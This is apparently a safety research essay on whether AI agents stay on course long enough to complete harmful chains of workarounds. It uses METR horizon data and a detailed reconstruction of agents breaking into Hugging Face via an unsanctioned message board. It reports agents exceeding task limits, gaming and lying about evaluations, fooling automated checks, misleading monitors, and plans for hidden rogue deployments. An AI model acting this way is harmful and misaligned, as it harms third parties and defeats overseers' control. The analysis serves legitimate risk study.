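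So premise 1 is false for data theft and for break-ins at single companies. The incidents are much weaker evidence about larger disasters, which might well need chains many times longer. The incidents also can't show how often long runs stay on course. Anthropic found the first three by searching about 141,000 transcripts for runs that had reached real systems, so an agent that got stuck at action 200 before reaching one would not have appeared in the results.

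### Why a confused agent may be easier to stop

The derailment argument is still partly right, because confused agents tend to attract attention. Any supplier who received Haiku's one-second ultimatum would know something was wrong. The repository removed Mythos 5's package within an hour, and Anthropic believes that all 15 systems that installed it belonged to security companies inspecting new software. None of the models tried to hide what it had done.

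An agent acting on a false belief also has less reason to resist correction than one pursuing a forbidden goal. When Anthropic replayed the Opus 4.7 run with a forceful note that access was prohibited, the model left the real company alone every time. In replays where the output included an explicit line that Mythos 5 was connected to a live machine on the public internet, the model never uploaded the package by its original route, but in 22% it looked for a simulated place to upload it instead. The research model stopped by itself after it recognised a real company's name. That may have been luck, since it backed off within ten actions in only 5.5% of replays from the same point.

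Accidents are therefore probably easier to contain than sustained pursuit of a harmful goal, if somebody notices them. The fourth incident happened in January 2026, and Anthropic did not find it until August. A model's convincing but mistaken reasoning can also mislead monitors. One of Anthropic's monitoring systems flagged only about 1% of Mythos 5's actions, because the model's written reasoning led the system to treat everything as simulated. Without that reasoning, the system flagged about 50%.

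The agent also has to be able to stop. After the early version of Opus 4.6 had cut itself off from its target, it tried to abandon the task, but a fault in the test software kept the run going. It tried seven more times and eventually broke into someone else's machine. Without the fault, this run would probably have ended the way premise 3 predicts. The automatic prompts in *Unfinished-Bench* similarly kept Gemma 4 12B going. But when Anthropic replayed the research model's run with a permitted way to quit, in every replay the model gave up within four turns of finding its target gone.

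## Whether more capable models stay on course for longer

Premise 4 of the derailment argument is that more capable models will keep going off course in long runs, and this will keep breaking their chains of workarounds. The best record of how models have changed is METR's series of time horizons, which grew from minutes in 2024 to at least 16 hours by spring 2026.

### The growth in time horizons

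This table gives the length of task, in human working time, at which each model succeeds about half the time:

| Model | Date of METR's figure | 50% time horizon |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | March 2025 | 59 minutes |
| o3 | April 2025 | 1 hour 32 minutes |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 2 hours 17 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | December 2025 | about 4.9 hours |
| GPT-5.2 | February 2026 | about 5.9 hours |
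| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | about 12 hours |
| Claude Mythos Preview (early version) | May 2026 | at least 16 hours |

The first three figures come from METR's original set of tasks. The others come from a larger set and include METR's March 2026 correction of a curve-fitting mistake. Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* puts recent growth at about tenfold a year, compared with about threefold before 2024.

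At 80% success the horizons are much shorter. A note by tdko on the forum LessWrong gives 20 minutes for o3 and 25 minutes for GPT-5, compared with about 15 for Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Between Claude 3.7 Sonnet and GPT-5, the 80% horizon grew by about two-thirds while the 50% horizon more than doubled. But over its whole record, METR finds the two trends very similar, and it expects horizons at still higher success rates to grow similarly. If so, models are becoming more reliable on short tasks as well as completing long ones more often.

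Individual time horizons are rough estimates, but there is little doubt that they are growing. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reworked METR's analysis to allow for uncertainty in the human times, including attempts where the human failed. Every version changed the doubling time by less than 10%. However, a systematic error in the human times could move the horizons themselves by a factor of 2.3 either way, so Opus 4.6's 12-hour horizon could be as short as 5 hours or as long as 28. It remains untested whether METR's stronger testers tended to take the harder tasks. If they did, the doubling time could be wrong too.

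METR's tasks can't measure horizons much beyond 16 hours because too few of them are that long. To find the task length at which a model's success rate falls to half, METR needs plenty of tasks that the model fails about half the time. In a February progress report, METR (2026) said that the original tasks mostly took people eight hours or less, and that the best models had nearly exhausted even the larger set. The larger set has 31 tasks of eight hours or more. Cotra (2026) points out in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* that the human times for long tasks are also more often guesses. The 95% confidence interval for Opus 4.6 runs from 5.3 to 66 hours, and METR's interval for the early Mythos Preview runs from 8.5 to 55. Even the lower end of the Mythos interval is more than three times GPT-5's central estimate.

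In January 2026, Cotra, who works at METR, forecast that the best horizon would reach about 24 hours by the end of the year. By March, Opus 4.6 had reached 12 hours, and Cotra considered the forecasts for software engineering much too conservative.

METR has since added longer tasks in a November update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), some capabilities are still growing exponentially, but models are weaker at tasks that require judgement than at coding.

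### Does a longer horizon mean more persistence?

A model that goes off course just as often could still have a longer horizon if it needs fewer steps. METR reports that agents often write in one go what a person would build piece by piece, so part of the growth in horizons may have little to do with staying on course.

But METR's long tasks do require an agent to stay on course. METR doesn't count a thousand one-hour maths problems as a thousand-hour task, because somebody could split them among a thousand workers. Its typical long task is more like debugging a complicated system, where each fix uncovers a new problem that makes sense only to someone who remembers what they have already tried. A chain of workarounds has a similar structure. In the office example, the agent learned about the spending limit only after it had used the borrowed login to reach the purchasing page.

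The source of the improvement also matters little for a chain of workarounds. An agent that gets into the purchasing system in 5 actions instead of 50 has fewer chances to go off course.

METR's curve gives a rough idea of the size of the change. With β = 1, lengthening the horizon from one hour to 12 raises the chance of completing an eight-hour task from 11% to 60%. The chance of completing a 40-hour task rises from 2.4% to 23%, though this estimate is much less certain.

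### More reliable and more incoherent

These results are compatible with the hot mess view, because error-incoherence is a share of the error and can rise while the error shrinks. Hägele and colleagues found mixed results on model size, but we can assume for the sake of argument that error-incoherence does rise with capability.

Take an agent whose work consists of hard steps and easy steps in equal numbers. An older model fails the hard steps 60% of the time and the easy ones 20% of the time. A newer model fails the hard steps 20% of the time and never fails the easy ones. A step that an agent fails with probability q contributes q² to the squared bias and q(1 − q) to the variance, and averaging over the two kinds of step gives:

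| | Older model | Newer model |
|---|---|---|
| Bias² | 0.20 | 0.02 |
| Variance | 0.20 | 0.08 |
| Error | 0.40 | 0.10 |
| Error-incoherence | 0.5 | 0.8 |
| Chance of completing two hard and two easy steps | 10% | 64% |

The newer model's errors are more incoherent by this measure, but it is about six times as likely to complete the four steps. Its variance fell from 0.20 to 0.08, and its error-incoherence rose only because its bias fell faster.

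Rising error-incoherence alone therefore doesn't support Premise 4. The premise holds only if total error on long runs stays high, but METR's results suggest that total error on graded tasks has been falling quickly.

### Training for persistence

The error is likely to keep falling because AI companies want to sell agents that do long jobs, and looping, forgetting the task and giving up are among the main failures that make an agent useless for such jobs.

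The training method also pushes models to stay on course for longer. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts tasks and training strengthens whatever led to a high score. An agent that wanders off halfway through a task gets no reward for it, so the habit should weaken. 80,000 Hours' *Landmark new METR report* (2026) describes developers as reinforcing models for being very aggressive about solving problems, or at least about convincing people they have solved them.

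A member of the hot mess team also expected smarter models to act more like optimisers of the outcomes that training rewards, but thought this didn't settle how much of the remaining error would be bias and how much would be variance. That split matters a lot for accidents that take only one error, like the meltdown at the power plant. But total error matters most for a chain of workarounds, because the agent has to get past every obstacle and either kind of error can stop it.

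The division does matter when the agent can retry, and then it weakens the derailment argument. For example, two agents might each fail one step in ten. The first agent's errors are perfectly consistent, so it fails the same steps on every attempt. The second agent's errors are scattered, so any step might fail on a given attempt. With one try per step, both complete about 66% of four-step chains. With a second try at each step, the consistent agent still completes 66%, while the scattered agent completes 96%.

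If the errors of more capable models are becoming more scattered, their retries will succeed more often, unless somebody reacts to the first failed attempt.

### Reliability on tasks nobody set

The best defense of the derailment argument is that all this reliability comes from tasks with a grader. Developers can train an agent to fix software because automatic tests show whether the fix works. They don't train it to spend three weeks secretly gaining power inside a company, and they would try to stop that behavior if they noticed it. An agent could therefore be very reliable at debugging and still be very bad at pursuing a goal nobody gave it.

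There is good evidence that agents are less reliable outside the graded tasks. METR has found that they do worse on messier tasks, and that their results are substantially worse when people judge the work as a whole than when automatic tests grade it. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) gave six models real tasks from the research organisation Epoch AI. None met the standard Epoch expects of an employee.

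Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compared benchmark forecasts with OpenAI's and Google's data on their own use of AI. An extrapolation from general benchmark scores, not a METR measurement, put the best model's 80% horizon at 26.7 hours on 1 September. Naam's ratios imply about 12 minutes for real work inside OpenAI and about 9 minutes inside Google. Comparing estimates for the same models narrows the gaps to 33-fold and 41-fold. One objection, which Naam addresses, is that staff may give agents jobs that nobody could do. The gaps are still large enough to matter to anyone who reads METR's horizons as a forecast for office work.

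They are weaker evidence that agents go off course, since an agent can also fall short by working steadily on the wrong thing. Workarounds also have a lower standard to meet. An agent with a correct password can get past a login page, even if Epoch might reject its research memo for being shallow.

### What the Frontier Risk Report found

The most relevant test is METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, published in May 2026. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR access to their most capable internal models, including the models' raw reasoning, and to confidential information about how the companies used and supervised them. METR assessed whether agents working inside these companies could start a "rogue deployment", meaning a set of agents running without human knowledge or permission.

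A rogue deployment could begin, as in the sales report example, with a workaround for an ordinary task. Agents usually have limited computing power, and an agent that runs out halfway through a hard task has a reason to look for more. 80,000 Hours considers this the main reason a model might have started a rogue deployment in mid-2026.

METR concluded that the agents plausibly had the means, motive and opportunity to start small rogue deployments, but could not have kept one going if the company had made a serious effort to shut it down.

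METR's *Progress Report* (2026) describes agents completing software projects that would take experts days or weeks, provided progress was easy to check. The agents did much worse where they needed strategic judgement or had to anticipate an opponent's actions. The report, as quoted by 80,000 Hours, describes them as "much weaker in domains that made hill-climbing difficult or risky". Hill-climbing here means making many small attempts and keeping whatever improves the result. When METR's tester put together 32 strategies for getting round Anthropic's oversight, half of them effective, the best internal Anthropic models could barely distinguish the effective ones from the rest.

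Other long, open-ended jobs went badly too. Claude Opus 4.7 had four days, $5,000 and internet access to make as much money as it could, and it made nothing in any of its four runs. An agent that Andon Labs put in charge of a shop in San Francisco ordered 1,000 toilet seat covers for the staff bathroom, then listed them for sale.

The best support for the derailment argument is the case of a rogue deployment that must survive for weeks against people who are looking for it. It must get a long series of things right, and one bad mistake can end it. That is close to the fixed sequence in which p^n applies, with few second chances and little feedback before it is too late.

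But METR's main explanation is poor judgement, which is different from losing course. Either problem makes the company safer, but developers are working hard to fix poor judgement. METR expected the robustness of possible rogue deployments "to increase substantially in the coming months". 80,000 Hours is less sure about the timing, because better strategy might come from scaling up current methods or need training methods that nobody has invented.

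The weakness was still present in November. For METR's update, models designed new AI evaluations, and METR's staff found none of them useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Neither task involves breaking into anything, so the results are only indirect evidence about rogue deployments. METR ran a second round of company assessments from August to October, according to its *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control*.

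The May report is also limited as evidence. Companies could withdraw unannounced and could ask for redactions. METR also acknowledges leaving out some unflattering claims that it could not solidly defend and that mattered little to its conclusions.

The report is much less reassuring about smaller chains. The agent in the office example used unapproved methods to pursue an approved aim. It could also tell immediately whether each step had succeeded, because it could see whether the password worked and whether the form raised the spending limit. Most of the chain therefore falls among the tasks at which METR found agents strongest.

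### What cheating implies

METR's data on cheating is the closest it has to a direct measurement of how often agents use unapproved methods. In at least 16% of the apparently successful runs on tasks that take people more than eight hours, the agent hacked the evaluation or cheated in some other way. On one programming task, Opus 4.6 tried to cheat in about 80% of its attempts once METR had made the task hard enough. Companies report much lower rates, probably because most of their tasks are easier.

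Defenders of the derailment argument can fairly point out that some apparent successes on long tasks were faked. Secure AI Now's *Frontier AI models are already misbehaving* describes an agent that faked a screenshot of a web app and presented it as proof that the work was complete. An agent that fakes its result has stopped working on the task, so such cheating ends a chain. It doesn't necessarily become rarer in newer models either. GPT-5.5 lied about completing an impossible programming task in 29% of samples, compared with 7% for the model before it and 10% for the one before that.

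Other cheating lets the model continue its task. In one METR test, Opus 4.6 was supposed to use an older model, GPT-3.5, through an account that had run out of credit. Opus 4.6 acknowledged in its reasoning that the instructions called for GPT-3.5, noted that the scorer checked only the output, and searched online until it found another AI model it could use for free. It then went on with the task. This is very like buying the £600 data set, though the stakes were smaller.

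The 16% also means that METR found no cheating in up to 84% of the successes on these long tasks. Most of the reliability therefore seems real, though METR may have missed some cheats.

METR's *Documented AI Agent Incidents* collects 44 cases in which agents took steps clearly against the user's intention. In 25 of them, the agent knowingly went beyond the limits of its task and also deceived someone. The list can't show how common such behaviour is, or whether it is growing. METR chose the most interesting cases from its own tests, and 21 of the 44 come from Anthropic's reports on its models, partly because Anthropic publishes a lot of detail.

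METR found that agents facing hard tasks routinely overreached or deceived people to finish them or appear to have finished. Outside artificial scenarios, it knew of no agent that had taken egregious steps to gain long-term power. So there is plenty of evidence that agents will use unapproved methods to keep working on a task, but very little that they persist in pursuing aims nobody approved.

Measured horizons also depend on how cheating is counted. In June, METR (2026) tested GPT-5.6 Sol, which cheated more often than any public model METR had tested with the same basic agent software. METR counts cheating as failure, which put the model's 50% horizon at about 11.3 hours. Excluding the runs with cheating raised it to 71 hours, with an interval from 13 to 11,400 hours, and counting them as successes raised it to more than 270 hours. METR considers none of these a robust measurement.

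The first method suits an employer who wants honest work. The last method is closer to the right way of counting for a chain of workarounds, but 270 hours is probably far too high, because a flaw in a test can be much easier to exploit than a company's payment system.

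## Whether a few completed chains are enough

Premise 5 of the derailment argument is that attempts are too few for rare completed chains to matter. If N agents each attempt a chain, and each completes it with probability q independently of the others, the chance that at least one succeeds is

1 − (1 − q)^N

If one attempt in a thousand succeeds, the chance of at least one completed chain is about 10% with 100 attempts, 63% with 1,000, and more than 99.99% with 10,000. As a rule of thumb, a completed chain becomes likely once the number of attempts, N, is larger than 1/q, where q is the chance that a single attempt succeeds. OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents in one set of tests in July 2026, so 10,000 attempts is realistic.

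One in a thousand is roughly the success rate that Ord's constant-hazard model gives for a chain ten times as long as the agent's 50% time horizon. For longer chains, the number of attempts needed depends enormously on the shape of the curve:

| Length of chain, in 50% horizons | Attempts for an even chance, constant hazard | Attempts for an even chance, Weibull with k = 0.6 |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | about 710 | about 11 |
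| 20 | about 727,000 | about 45 |
| 50 | about 780 trillion | about 970 |

If the hazard is constant, nobody will ever run enough agents to complete a chain 50 horizons long. If the Weibull curve is right, a thousand attempts would probably be enough. We can't tell from METR's data which curve is right for tasks that long. The last column is also only correct if attempts are independent, which is doubtful, since the Weibull curve may get its shape only from a mix of easy and impossible tasks.

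### When attempts fail together

A thousand copies of one model share the same blind spots and may all face the same locked door. Suppose there is a 90% chance that a chain is impossible for every one of them, perhaps because the payment system has no flaw to find. In the other 10% of cases, each attempt succeeds with probability 1%. A single attempt still has a 0.1% chance overall, but extra attempts now help much less:

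| Attempts | Independent attempts | 90% chance that the chain is impossible for all |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1% | 0.1% |
| 100 | 9.5% | 6.3% |
| 1,000 | 63% | 10% |
| 10,000 | over 99.99% | 10% |

More attempts cannot raise the total above 10%. This is a strong reply to the many-attempts objection, and evidence supports it. GPT-5 failed every time on a third of the tasks near its horizon, and when it tried repeatedly to fix the same software problem, its fixes tended to contain the same misreading.

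The reply is less comforting than it looks, though, because 10,000 attempts produce ten completed chains on average in both columns. When the attempts share their failures, nine companies in ten see no completed chains and the tenth sees about a hundred. A year without any is therefore weak evidence that a company is one of the nine, especially if its agents made few attempts that year.

The 10% ceiling also applies to only one obstacle. If 20 companies build their payment systems separately, and each system has a 10% chance of containing a flaw that agents can exploit, the chance that at least one system has such a flaw is 88%. If all 20 companies buy the same system from one supplier, that chance falls to 10%, but if the system has a flaw, all 20 companies have it.

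### When one completion is enough

One completed chain is enough if nobody can undo the harm. A company can't recall private data once strangers have copied it, and it can't restore records it never backed up.

One completion can also be enough if other agents can copy the result. A password that one agent finds will work for every agent that learns it, and repeating a known way around an approval rule takes much less skill than discovering it. So q may be tiny for the first agent and close to 1 for an agent that copies it.

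Other harms need continued effort. For example, a rogue deployment has to keep running while people look for it. METR's Frontier Risk Report considers this situation. If the company has a 10% chance each day of finding and removing the agents, only about 4% of these deployments last 30 days. On average, agents would need to start about 24 deployments for one to last that long. Premise 5 is much more plausible for harms like this than for theft or deletion.

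### Noticing the failures in time

Failed attempts leave traces, such as locked accounts and odd emails, so running more agents also gives people more chances to notice. Suppose a company plans to run 100 agents a day for 100 days. Each attempt has a 0.1% chance of completing a harmful chain and a 1% chance of failing in a way that somebody notices. The first time anyone notices, the company stops all its agents. The chance that a chain is complete by then is

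0.001 / (0.001 + 0.01) ≈ 9%

Without detection, the chance over the 10,000 planned attempts would be more than 99.99%. With detection, the company will probably stop its agents within the first few days, so planning a million attempts instead of 10,000 would make almost no difference.

This protection depends on a quick response. If the company spends two weeks investigating while the agents keep running, another 1,400 attempts go ahead and the overall chance of a completed chain rises to about 78%. If it stops only the run that somebody noticed, a completed chain is again almost certain. Starting all 10,000 agents at once also weakens the protection, because a chain may be complete before anyone has read the first alert.

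### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and datasets. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) reconstructs the agents' side of the incident from about 1,300 transcripts and the messages the agents sent one another. Wijk and Cotra work at METR, and Greenblatt is chief scientist at Redwood Research.

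OpenAI was testing several models on ExploitGym, a set of 898 computer security tasks. In each task, an agent receives a program with a known flaw and must use that flaw to retrieve a secret code. Some tasks are unintentionally impossible because the flaw can't reveal the code. ExploitGym's developers estimate that this problem affects 30 to 40% of the target programs.

From 7 July, OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents on these tasks, some with budgets large enough to run for days. OpenAI intended the agents to work alone, but they all installed software through the same internal service, where they could see traces of one another. On 8 July, one agent concluded that its task was impossible and left a note in the service asking for ideas. Three hours later, 53 agents had posted 1,188 messages. By the end of 13 July, about 1,200 agents had used this unsanctioned message board to send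 over 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 of them had taken part in the attack on Hugging Face.

The board mostly attracted agents that were stuck. OpenAI found that 93% of the tasks discussed there came from a set of 198 that none of its models had ever solved, and that the main participants were agents using a very large amount of reasoning effort. Under premise 2, we would expect such agents to lose their way, and in a sense many did. One remarked that it had "diverged into swarm/auxiliary" work. But the extra effort also gave them more chances to find the board and become useful to the attack.

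Within hours of the first note, the agents had worked out how to produce the secret codes without solving the tasks. They could have submitted these codes for full marks. But they had read the research paper on ExploitGym, and they believed a scorer would read their transcripts and reject any code obtained in the wrong way. They spent days trying to fool this scorer, although OpenAI's version of the test didn't have one.

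The attack on Hugging Face grew out of this mistake. On 9 July, the agent that had started the board noticed a restricted dataset on Hugging Face and asked the others for login details. The next day, a second agent found working ones that someone had left exposed online. Early on 11 July, the same agent found a way to read private files on a Hugging Face server. Another agent repeated the result and posted it, and hundreds of others stopped what they were doing to join in. That afternoon, an agent became able to run its own commands on a server, and by the next morning the agents had spread much further. According to OpenAI's technical report, agents ran commands on 41 servers and downloaded four private code repositories. Hugging Face shut them out on 13 July.

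Most of the agents wanted information about the imaginary check. Wijk and colleagues had an AI model classify the motives of 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour, and 97 showed an interest in the scorer. Many had no clear idea how Hugging Face would help, but hoped to find something interesting and share it.

This was a chain of workarounds in which each step made the next possible. But several agents shared the work, and many others contributed tools and advice.

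### Coordinators, volunteers and quarrels

About ten hours after the board opened, a new agent joined with the same task as the board's founder and a much larger budget. The founder sent it a file of notes, and the new agent then went on to send out hundreds of assignments. While it was active, it issued about a tenth of all the assignments on the board, and nine of 30 randomly chosen agents had received work that traced back to it. But many agents were already working on the same projects, and other agents coordinated most of the Hugging Face attack.

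Some agents gave up their own runs to help the rest. The scorer started only after an agent had submitted its answer and could no longer act, so no agent could watch its own scoring. To get around this, agents nearing the end of their budgets left behind small programs that would report to the board once scoring began. These programs did nothing for the agents that left them, and could make those agents fail by interfering with the scoring.

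The coordinator appointed recruiters to find volunteers, and some recruiters pressed hard. One agent had promised to run an experiment that would almost certainly ruin its own task, then tried to put it off for two hours. Another agent told it to keep its word, arguing that it had already lost its chance of a good score and that the result could save hundreds. The first agent seems to have gone ahead. On 11 July, a recruited agent sent back the beginning of the command that ran the scorer, and later agents used this to design more precise experiments.

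Even a crash could be useful to the other agents. One agent tried an action that might end its run permanently, promised to report the outcome on the board, and never posted again. Within about ten minutes, other agents were warning everyone not to repeat the test. The formula for independent attempts counts that run only as a failure and leaves out what the other agents learned from it.

The collective was also badly organised. The coordinator complained of "too many duplicate efforts". Agents invented signals such as HOLD and VETO to avoid interfering with one another, but one agent announced a risky step, allowed about 40 seconds for objections, and went ahead when nobody replied. Another discovered that someone had changed its files despite its HOLD. A third accidentally impersonated a colleague and set off an action nobody wanted. Some agents then began signing their messages cryptographically.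 OpenAI quotes an agent complaining that another agent's programs were blocking a queue and that it had ignored requests to pause them.

Wijk and colleagues could not tell how much of this coordination helped the agents and how much distracted them. By everyday standards, the collective was incoherent, with parts that regularly undermined one another, as they do in a large company. Even so, enough agents stayed on the Hugging Face project for long enough to break in.

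### Notes that outlast a run

The derailment argument depends on a chain taking place within one run, so that it ends when the run goes off course. But if agents share notes, when one crashes, goes off course or runs out of budget, another can pick up the work from the first agent's last useful message.

Suppose a chain has five steps, an agent has a 10% chance of completing each, and any failure ends its run. One agent has a 0.1^5 chance of completing the whole chain, or one in 100,000. If 100 agents try separately, the chance that at least one succeeds is about 0.1%.

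Suppose the same 100 agents share notes, and 20 of them try each step, starting from where the last success left off. The chance that at least one of the 20 completes a given step is 1 − 0.9^20, or 87.8%, and the chance that the group completes all five steps is 0.878^5, or about 52%. Each agent still has only a 10% chance of completing its step, so about 90 of the 100 attempts fail.

A good counterargument is that splitting a task among fresh agents can make success less likely. If the hazard rate falls as a run goes on, an agent is most likely to fail near the start, and every fresh agent faces that risk again. An agent with a one-hour horizon and k = 0.6 completes an eight-hour task in a single run about 9% of the time. If eight fresh agents each do one hour of the task, and each succeeds half the time, they all succeed only 0.4% of the time, less than a twentieth as often.

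This holds if each piece gets one try. Suppose instead that up to five agents can try each piece, and somebody saves every piece they complete. The chance of finishing a given piece is then 1 − 0.5^5, or 97%, and the chance of finishing all eight is 78%, with at most 40 hours of work. Spending the same 40 hours on five attempts at the whole eight-hour task would succeed 37% of the time. Saving progress can therefore more than make up for the disadvantage of restarting.

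For this to work, agents need to recognise when a step has succeeded, and their notes must be accurate enough to use. The attack on Hugging Face met both conditions, since a login either works or doesn't, and agents often reproduced a discovery before relying on it. A new agent with good notes may also avoid some of the risky early stage. When the coordinator read the founder's file, it noted that its predecessor had already inspected one piece of code, so it didn't need to inspect it again.

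Shared notes can also spread errors. The agents told each other that the scorer was strict, and they warned new arrivals about it before the new arrivals could find out for themselves. This correlated failure kept all of them from succeeding easily by submitting the codes they already had. It also gave them a reason to keep going, which was bad for Hugging Face.

The agents' habits persisted after OpenAI erased their notes. Agents had built an earlier message board in the same service during May and June, which was lost when OpenAI rebuilt the service in early July. Agents had a new board running within about a day of the tests restarting. According to OpenAI's technical report, the research model behind the new board had gone through training while the earlier one existed, which may explain why its agents built another so quickly. After 13 July, a later group of agents rediscovered the new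 board and adopted the message-signing system the first group had invented.

### The alerts before the attack

With so many agents active, a monitoring tool alerted OpenAI on 27 June to suspicious activity on its research network. According to the technical report, staff traced this to an ExploitGym test whose agents were using the shared service as an improvised message board. The on-call staff advised that there was no need to stop the test.

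On 4 July, heavy traffic from the agents brought the service down. A second alert followed the next day, and staff found that somebody or something had gained administrator-level control of the service. They took it offline, closed the routes they had found, and restarted the tests on 7 July. In late May, a different team had seen agents using a message board, but the people leading the response did not understand what the board meant.

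OpenAI next detected suspicious activity on 19 July, six days after Hugging Face had shut the agents out, and on 20 July connected it to the break-in. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) concludes that the company missed some warnings and failed to act on others.

This resembles the company in the earlier example that notices a failure and keeps its agents running. The chance of detection was high, since the first alert came two weeks before the attack on Hugging Face, but the response was weak. OpenAI stopped long enough to close particular routes, then gave thousands of new agents the same impossible tasks and a shared service where they could leave notes.

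A better monitor would probably have caught the agents, since they were not subtle. One wrote "OH MY GOD! There is a shared message board" in its reasoning when it found the board. OpenAI believes the safeguards on its released products would have flagged the behaviour. Wijk and colleagues found only weak and rare signs that agents were trying to hide from people, although many worked hard to deceive automated checks.

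A search of all the transcripts found between three and six agents that considered alerting a human, and none did. One agent recognised the attack as malicious and refused to take part. Another vetoed a plan to email the owner of a private dataset, judging that this would be social engineering, but the same agent had found the login details and first got into Hugging Face's files. With hundreds of agents available, the others can continue when one refuses.

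### What the agents failed to do

The incident gives the derailment argument some support. Between 8 and 13 July, the agents did not find a general way to fool the scorer. They built easier versions of their target programs but never got the test to use them. They failed to remove evidence from their past records, and they could not reliably predict or trigger the system resets that several of their plans required. Wijk and colleagues suspect that at least one of the big projects may have been based on a misunderstanding from the start. Despite the agents' work, OpenAI found no improvement in their scores.

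Activity also fell sharply once key agents stopped. At about 01:30 on 12 July, a large share of the agents on the board ended their runs. By early that morning, all 11 of the agents that an AI classifier had ranked as the attack's most important coordinators had stopped. The attack had produced little about the scorer. The first coordinator had hoped that Hugging Face's systems might be connected to the ExploitGym targets. It seemed to lose interest when other agents found no connection, though its run ended at about the same time. When Hugging Face cut off the remaining agents, several decided to wait for access to return.

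Even with shared notes, the collective relied on a small number of long runs, and work slowed when they ended. But those runs don't seem to have ended through derailment. Wijk and colleagues think an outside process probably killed them, because so many stopped at once and the investigators saw no agents discussing a time when many budgets would run out together. They did not inspect the ends of the transcripts, so the cause remains unknown. The slowdown may have been an accident of the test system, and nobody knows how far the agents would have got if the runs had continued.

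The decline was also temporary. On 13 July, agents took control of the shared service again, and by 19 July they had administrator access to one of OpenAI's research clusters. Wijk and colleagues did not investigate those six days, so their list of failures covers only the earlier events.

More importantly, the agents did serious harm without achieving any of their main goals. They broke into Hugging Face as an intermediate step in a plan to win marks they could already have had. If "completing the chain" means achieving the agents' own aim, no agent completed it, yet Hugging Face still had intruders on its servers and lost private data. When estimating q, it makes more sense to count every run or group of runs that reaches a harmful step, whatever was supposed to come afterwards.

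### How far the incident generalises

Cotra's personal assessment was much more alarming than the joint report's. It placed the incident more than halfway from the simple cheating of six months earlier to a full AI takeover. The earlier cases typically involved one agent editing a test or opening an answer file. In this incident, more than a thousand agents cooperated on projects that outlasted individual runs, and some gave up their own chances for the group. Cotra expected leading agents to be capable of starting a lasting, hidden rogue deployment inside an AI company within another six months, by about the end of February 2027. Such a deployment might recruit newer models and weaken the systems meant to detect it.

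The comparison with earlier cheating is fair, and the evidence about handing work from one agent to another supports it. "Halfway" is harder to assess, because there is no agreed scale and the second half could be far more difficult. These agents operated for days with almost nobody opposing them, and they left tens of thousands of readable messages. A hidden deployment would have to survive people actively looking for it. Cotra replies that the agents were hardly trying to fool humans and might have hidden much better if they had been. That is possible, but we can't tell from the transcripts how well they would have done.

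The investigation had serious limits, most of which Wijk and colleagues themselves describe. OpenAI set the dates and agreed with the investigators on seven questions, six of which were close to ones the investigators had earlier suggested for such investigations. The agreement did not cover how the behaviour had arisen in training, whether it was part of a wider pattern, or whether the agents would have done something worse in other circumstances. The investigators spent six days at the company and could not run the model responsible for most of the activity. OpenAI could also remove non-public information from the report, though the investigators state that it made no undisclosed removals that were important to their conclusions. Some readers objected to calling an investigation on these terms independent.

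The investigators also had to rely on AI agents for most of the analysis, because the transcripts were far too long to read. Those agents ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, a model that had taken part in the attack. The analysis agents made errors and tended to adopt the viewpoint of whichever agent they were reading about. One analysis failed to make clear that an agent had been plainly deceptive. The anecdotes about clever teamwork and noble sacrifice may therefore be somewhat flattering. The basic counts are more reliable. When the investigators checked 100 random messages, they could trace 99 to an agent in their collection.

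*OpenAI offers straight laced postmortem* criticizes OpenAI's technical report for including essentially none of the models' own reasoning and for treating the problem as mostly prosaic. The accompanying blog post quotes some of that reasoning, but only in short fragments.

The biggest gap for the derailment argument is that the incident can't show how often long runs go off course. Wijk and colleagues examined only agents that had used the board, at most a few per cent of the tens of thousands that OpenAI launched. The rest may have solved their tasks, given up or gone in circles. The break-in could have happened even if nearly all the long runs went off course.

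The incident was unusual in several ways. About 95% of the agents involved ran on a research model that OpenAI never intended to release and described as "highly-persistent". OpenAI had turned off some safeguards to measure the models' full abilities. The task was to exploit software, so the agents were already reasoning about break-ins, and many of them had no legitimate way to succeed. A company using a released model to process invoices should expect much less of this behaviour per agent.

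But the other 5% or so ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, which was publicly available, though without its usual security filters. OpenAI researchers also told the investigators that their models had tended to create unauthorised message boards since at least May, and similar boards have appeared among other companies' agents.

Ordinary offices also provide some of the conditions on purpose. Their agents share folders, tickets and project notes, so they can continue one another's work without a secret message board. But many offices don't have a large number of agents stuck on the same thing. The agents in July had different tasks, but they cooperated because they all believed in the same scorer. The nearest equivalent in the invented company would be several hundred agents that keep hitting the £200 spending limit and share a folder where the first to get past it writes down how.
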